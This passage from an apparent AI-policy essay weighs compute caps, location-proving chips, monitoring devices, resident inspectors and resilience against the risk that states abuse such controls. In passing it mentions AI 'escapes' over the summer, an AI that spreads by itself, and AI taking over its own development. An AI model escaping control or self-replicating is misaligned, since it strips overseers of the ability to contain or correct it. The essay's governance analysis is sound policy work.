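### Rules that harden, and governments that abuse them

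Early measures can become hard to reverse, as the Centre for Future Generations warned about the AI Act. A limit on compute would soon give inspectors, suppliers of monitoring devices and licensed data centres an interest in keeping it. If AI progress turned out to depend mostly on data, they might defend the limit even though it no longer prevented anything.

Barnett could reply that people can repeal a bad rule more easily than they can recall a leaked model. That is true of a chip register with an expiry date, but less true of his proposals about who should own chips. He suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent computing power instead, so that chips stay in a few large sites. A small buyer could then lose access in one evening, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Cloud companies would also have a strong commercial reason to defend the arrangement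 after it stopped serving its safety purpose.

State abuse is a greater danger. Barnett wants new chips to work only if they continuously prove their location. Whoever decides which locations are acceptable could switch off the chips of a university, or of a newspaper that used AI to investigate the government. Monitors that could identify a banned workload might also reveal an opposition party's plans, and regular interviews would tell officials what every leading researcher was working on. Torges attributed nearly two-thirds of his estimated risk of extreme power concentration to routes that include a head of government. A regulatory regime that raised that risk would be worth having only if it greatly reduced other dangers.

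International inspection offers some protection, because a president would find it hard to run a secret AI programme with a rival's inspectors in the data centres. A cap on training would also limit the strength of any AI that a government could use against its own people. But foreign inspectors would have little reason to object to domestic spying, and two governments that jointly controlled the world's chips could form the kind of cartel Torges describes. Designers could reduce the risk by making devices report only whether a large training run is under way, and by requiring a court's consent before anyone disables a chip. Both safeguards would need to be in place before governments installed the devices, because a state that already had complete visibility would be reluctant to give it up.

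### Resilience, or more evidence

The Centre for Future Generations puts more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. It wants defences that develop along with the threats, governments with more technical staff, and institutions that can revise their rules quickly. These measures are useful even if the predictions behind them are wrong, and they give no one control over the world's chips. They suit harms that people can recover from and learn from, such as cyberattacks, after which defenders can repair the flaw and restore the system.

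Resilience helps much less against an AI that spreads by itself, or against a leaked model that helps make a new disease. Even against cyberattacks, it depends on having time to repair flaws, and Anthropic gave defenders time by restricting Mythos. Some ability to restrain AI therefore makes resilience more effective. The two policies compete mainly for money and political attention.

The Centre also expects that serious international cooperation may become possible only after incidents grave enough to force leaders to act. If that is right, the timing of Barnett's plan is a problem, because he wants governments to agree before a dangerous model exists. The summer's escapes have not led to anything close to inspections. A worse incident might produce a treaty, but the model involved might also make that treaty unenforceable. Countries could test monitoring devices on a few of their own data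 centres now, so that a working system is ready if leaders suddenly want one.

Others would rather wait for better evidence, but companies already have much of what these people would want to know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check them, and METR says much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. Naam, who thinks the forecasts are badly wrong, called Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible and wants companies to compete to publish such data.

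On this point he and Barnett want much the same thing. Barnett recommends mandatory reports, protection for employees who raise concerns, and permanent inspectors at AI companies, like those the American nuclear regulator stations at power plants. These inspectors could see the figures Anthropic withheld and keep them from its competitors. Their reports would give governments a reason to leave developers alone for longer if Naam is right. If Davidson is right, officials would learn that AI was taking over its own development while they could still decide whether to allow it.
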